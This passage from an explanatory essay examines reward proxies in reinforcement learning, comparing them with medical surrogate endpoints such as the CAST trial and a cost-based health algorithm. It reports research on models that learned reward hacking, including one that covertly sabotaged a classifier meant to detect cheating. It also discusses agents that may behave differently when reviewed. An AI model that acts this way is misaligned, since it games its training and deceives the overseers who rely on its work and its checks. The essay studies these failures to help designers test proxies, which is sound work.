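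The researchers then asked the model to write a classifier for detecting reward hacking. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a summary of the study, reports that the model's reasoning discussed making the classifier ineffective while appearing to comply, and that the sabotaged classifiers were only 65% as effective as normal ones. The model had received no coding reward for sabotage.

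The researchers tried three kinds of mitigation. The first was to stop the cheating, either by penalising it whenever a classifier detected it or by giving enough weight to a reward model based on preferences. Both methods worked, but the researchers doubted that designers could rely on them, because more capable models may find subtler hacks and it's hard for designers to know whether they have caught them all. The second was ordinary safety training with human feedback. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversations like those in the training but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

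The most effective method, inoculation prompting, can work without preventing the cheating. The researchers added one line to the training instructions telling the model that such cheating was acceptable in that setting. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), which reproduces part of the study, says this substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour. The researchers suspect that models learn in pretraining to associate cheating with being malicious, and that the extra line breaks this association. If they are right, how far the harm spreads depends on what the model associates with cheating as well as on the reward.

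*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a later experiment that trained two other models, GPT-OSS and Kimi, to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Both learned to cheat reliably, and they also cheated in some unfamiliar situations, including a chess test. But they showed almost no other misbehaviour, much less than Anthropic's models had. The models and training differed from Anthropic's in several ways, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

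Anthropic returned to the subject in 2026, when it assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models but could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer production models, and suggested that this was due to better training environments. Its pre-release tests had not revealed problems this severe, so it added tests for the behaviour, but it says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to identify reliably before release. It also referred to its 31 August post, which discussed how reducing reward hacking can become harder.

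### Simplicity, faulty checks and strong optimisers

Longer descriptions didn't make the other rewards safer. DeepSeek trained for thousands of steps on two short rules but limited its elaborate preference rewards to 400 steps. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed had about 26 criteria per prompt and still gave little weight to whether the answer was true. These comparisons involve different tasks, so they don't prove that short rules are better, but they do show that a reward can have many criteria and still miss what matters.

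Some of the failures occurred because the reward left out relevant features. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages because nothing in its reward discouraged it, and the medical model wrote long, inaccurate answers that met the listed criteria. A more accurate version of the same check would not have helped in either case. DeepSeek had to add a reward term for language consistency, and the rubrics needed more weight on correctness and brevity.

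Other failures came from faulty checks. The clearest evidence is the comparison of judges, because Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the judge, and the weak one gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one. The loopholes in Anthropic's coding environments were also faults in the checks, since the tests were supposed to reward working code. But not every such fault was due to carelessness, because even the strong judge made mistakes and designers can't anticipate every loophole an agent might find.

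Stronger optimisation makes both problems worse. With the weak judge, the share of incorrect new credits rose during training although the rubric and judge stayed the same. The share rose by about 25 points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so larger models were not noticeably better at exploiting the judge. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that what a policy can already do determines whether it finds an exploit. In one experiment it cites, a Llama model resisted hacking even after the researchers primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A check that worked when training one model may therefore fail with another.

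## How to test whether a proxy is good enough

The same proxy can work with one model and fail with another, so designers can't tell whether it is good enough from its definition alone. Medical researchers have a similar problem. They often can't wait years to find out whether a treatment prevents deaths, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, and they have formal criteria for when that is acceptable.

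### Prentice's criterion

In medicine, the quicker measure is a surrogate endpoint, and the outcome that matters is the true endpoint. The biostatistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. He turned this into a condition that researchers can check against data:

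λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

If the true endpoint is death, λ is the death rate at time t, S is the surrogate's history up to that time, and x is the treatment. The condition means that once we know the surrogate's history, knowing which treatment a patient received doesn't help us predict their risk of death any better. The surrogate must also help to predict death, and a treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out exactly when we average the risk across patients.

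Suppose 10% of heart patients with frequent irregular heartbeats die within a year, compared with 5% of other heart patients. A drug reduces the share of patients with frequent irregular heartbeats from 60% to 20%. If the death rate within each group stays the same, the drug lowers the overall death rate from 8% to 6%. But if the drug also adds 3 percentage points to everyone's risk in some other way, the overall death rate rises to 9%, even though the proxy (the share of patients with frequent irregular heartbeats) improves just as much.

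Whether a surrogate is valid depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, because they could prevent heart disease without affecting blood pressure.

Few measures are likely to meet this condition exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard "very high, and probably unrealistic", and Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the criteria are hard to verify. Prentice himself was somewhat pessimistic, citing a large trial in which the treated group improved its blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol but did not get the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

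### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular beats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing those beats with drugs would save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried the drugs, and one of the three drugs suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. So the proxy had already improved in every patient whose survival the researchers compared.

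After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped giving both drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died (Journal Watch, *Final report CAST study*, 1991).

Irregular beats were correlated with death, but that didn't show that reducing the beats would reduce deaths. The beats might only have been a sign of a damaged heart. That alone would have made the drugs useless but not deadly. Deaths more than doubled, so the drugs must have done harm that the count of irregular beats didn't capture, and the researchers could not explain how they did it.

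Evidence against a proxy, like evidence for it, may apply only to the cases studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the CAST result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial didn't study.

In this comparison, training on a proxy corresponds to a treatment, but it has more opportunities to go wrong than a drug does. The three drugs tested in CAST could not adapt to how the researchers counted heartbeats, whereas reinforcement learning makes thousands of adjustments to a policy and keeps those that raise the proxy.

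### Health spending as a stand-in for health

A proxy can also fail without any training on it, because it never measured what people assumed. American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. The industry estimates that these tools cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one that was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs but predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost summarises health needs efficiently and is available in many data sets (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*).

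The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital and compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the system automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold, would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

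The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have exposed the problem. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, partly because they had more difficulty getting care.

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

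| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of group who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look fairly similar on the first two measures, so someone who judged them only by such averages could have defended any of them. But one model selected almost twice as large a share of Black patients as another.

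The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the new target included health and the researchers judged it by a measure of health. A count of diagnoses is also a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. But blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

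### Construct validity

Nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly, so psychologists have long had to ask whether a test measures what its name suggests. They call this property construct validity, and they assess it by checking whether the test covers every important part of the concept, predicts later performance, and correlates with tests of similar things but not with tests of unrelated ones.

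Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied these ideas to benchmarks for language models. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced benchmarks. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

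These figures are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

One of its examples is the AIME, the mathematics competition that DeepSeek used to measure its model's progress. Students take it without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. A reward based on such questions has the same problem, because a model can get full marks without learning harder arithmetic.

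### An audit of a pass/fail score

The SWE-bench benchmark uses much the same pass/fail rule as the coding agent's reward. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified.

Two years later, the company audited that set and stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests accepted only one of several reasonable fixes, while others checked for behaviour that the problem description didn't mention. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and it recommended a different benchmark,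 SWE-bench Pro, until better ones were ready.

Of the 138 problems audited, 82 (59.4%) had such faults, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty, even though three experts had approved each one. The 59.4% rate may not hold for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model had trouble with.

OpenAI looked for correct patches that fail the tests, while METR looked for unacceptable patches that pass them. Designers need to check for both because they affect training differently. A test that rejects correct fixes gives the agent a reason to guess the details the test checks for, or to recall the original patch if it has seen it. When a test accepts bad patches, training reinforces them directly.

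### Do reward-model benchmarks predict training results?

Researchers usually test reward models by ranking accuracy, partly because, as Shang and colleagues note, this test requires only people's preferences between answers, not the true reward. But designers want to know what kind of policy they will get by training on the reward model.

In RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025), a reward model usually has to score one good answer above three worse ones. Scores on the benchmark predicted well how a reward model would perform in best-of-n sampling, where the base policy writes all the answers, but they predicted reinforcement learning results less reliably. A reward model with a high score could still train a policy poorly, for example if the two came from different base model families. Harm-aware accuracy isn't a reliable guide either.

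A reward model's usefulness depends on the policy being trained and the training method, much as a surrogate endpoint's validity depends on the treatments being tested. A benchmark can help designers rule out bad reward models, but designers still have to train a policy with the one they choose and examine the policy's outputs.

### Five tests

These cases suggest five tests that a proxy should pass before designers rely on it:

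1. On ordinary outputs from the base policy, the proxy agrees with a costlier and more trustworthy measure.
2. It still agrees with that measure after training on the proxy.
3. People have looked for valued features that the proxy omits, and have found none whose loss would outweigh the gains.
4. The designers have a rule, set in advance, for when to stop training.
5. The proxy passes again when the model becomes more capable.

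For the coding agent, the more labor-intensive measure could be a review by maintainers who don't know whether a patch passed its tests or which version of the agent wrote it. They should also review some patches that failed, since OpenAI found that tests can reject correct fixes.

Agreement between the proxy and the goal before training is not enough, because training can weaken it. Suppose the base agent's patches pass the tests 30% of the time, and maintainers would accept 60% of those that pass. For simplicity, assume they would accept none of the patches that fail. The agent then produces an acceptable patch in 18% of attempts. After training, its patches pass 50% of the time. If Prentice's condition holds, maintainers would still accept 60% of the passing patches, so the agent produces an acceptable patch in 30% of attempts. If they would accept only 36%, the agent still produces an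 acceptable patch in 18% of attempts, so training has not improved it. If they would accept less than 36%, training has made the agent worse.

Any acceptance rate above 36% meets the improvement standard, so a proxy can fail Prentice's condition and still be worth using. But designers need enough reviews to tell whether the rate is that high. Suppose maintainers review 100 passing patches from each version and accept 60 from the base agent and 45 from the trained one. The estimated share of attempts that produce an acceptable patch rises from 18% to 22.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −1.2 to 10.2 percentage points. With 400 patches from each version and the same acceptance rates, the interval runs from 1.7 to 7.3 points, which is good evidence of improvement.

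To find features the proxy omits, designers should ask maintainers to explain their decisions in their own words, because a checklist would limit them to features the designers had already thought of. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel preferred a trained medical model when judging with the rubric but preferred the base model when judging without it. Designers can also use Obermeyer and colleagues' method to compare groups of outputs with the same score. For example, they could check whether passing patches to login code contain more security flaws than passing patches to other code.

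A stopping rule is necessary because the pass rate can keep rising after the quality of the patches has started to fall. The designers might review a sample after every 200 training steps and stop if the estimated share of acceptable patches drops twice in a row. They should set the rule beforehand, or they may be tempted to explain away a bad result. If they then choose the version with the best reviews, they should review a fresh sample from it, because the top result in a noisy comparison is usually due partly to luck.

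Tests of a new model can sometimes build on earlier results. Prentice thought a surrogate validated for one screening programme might also serve for similar ones, and a small update to an agent may likewise need only a small sample. But a model that can do something new, such as edit the program that runs its tests, needs a full review, because it may be able to raise its score in ways the previous model could not.

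The coding agent's reward has so far not convincingly passed any of these tests. In METR's study, which comes closest to the first test, the maintainers' judgments often differed from the automated test results.

### If people can measure the true objective, why use a proxy?

If maintainers can judge patches, the designers could use those judgements as the reward. Neth raised this objection to methods that require people to measure every feature they value, and it seems to apply here too.

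Human review can be practical for checking a proxy even when it is too slow for training, because checking requires far fewer judgements. Suppose training runs for 10,000 steps with 500 attempted patches per step, and a maintainer takes half an hour to review each patch. Reviewing every attempt would take 2.5 million hours. Reviewing 400 patches from before training and 400 from after it would take 400 hours. The tests can score all 5 million attempts, while maintainers review the smaller sample to check whether the scores still measure what the designers think they measure.

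CAST divided the work in the same way. Counting irregular beats was a quick way to select drugs, but only a trial that counted deaths could show whether they helped. One such trial gave evidence about a treatment that doctors could otherwise have given to many more people.

The measure used to check the proxy can also be wrong. Maintainers reviewing a patch can't tell how much trouble it will cause in five years. And if designers keep adjusting the reward until the reviews improve, they may end up with patches that merely look good to reviewers. This risk is smaller than the risk of training on the reviews directly, because choosing among ten versions of an agent applies much less optimization pressure than training on millions of scored attempts. But the risk grows with every round of adjustments.

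### When nobody can check

Sometimes the true objective can't be measured even occasionally. The harm may take years to appear, as with a security flaw that nobody notices, or the work may be too difficult for any available expert to judge. A disaster may be so rare that no sample of practical size would include one. A capable agent might also recognise when people are reviewing its work and behave differently the rest of the time, in which case reviewing a larger sample wouldn't help.

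Designers can still run partial checks in some of these cases. They can plant known security flaws in patches and see whether the reward detects them, although this tests only for the kinds of flaw they thought to plant. They can also follow a sample of patches for a year and count the bugs users report, but by then they may have replaced the agent several times. If an agent hides its behaviour from reviewers, designers would need evidence that doesn't depend on its cooperation, such as complete records of what it did when it had no reason to expect a review.

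Without such evidence, designers can't show that training on the proxy has improved the system. Using it might still be justified if the alternatives are worse, but the designers would be like doctors before CAST, who could see that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but didn't know how many patients died.
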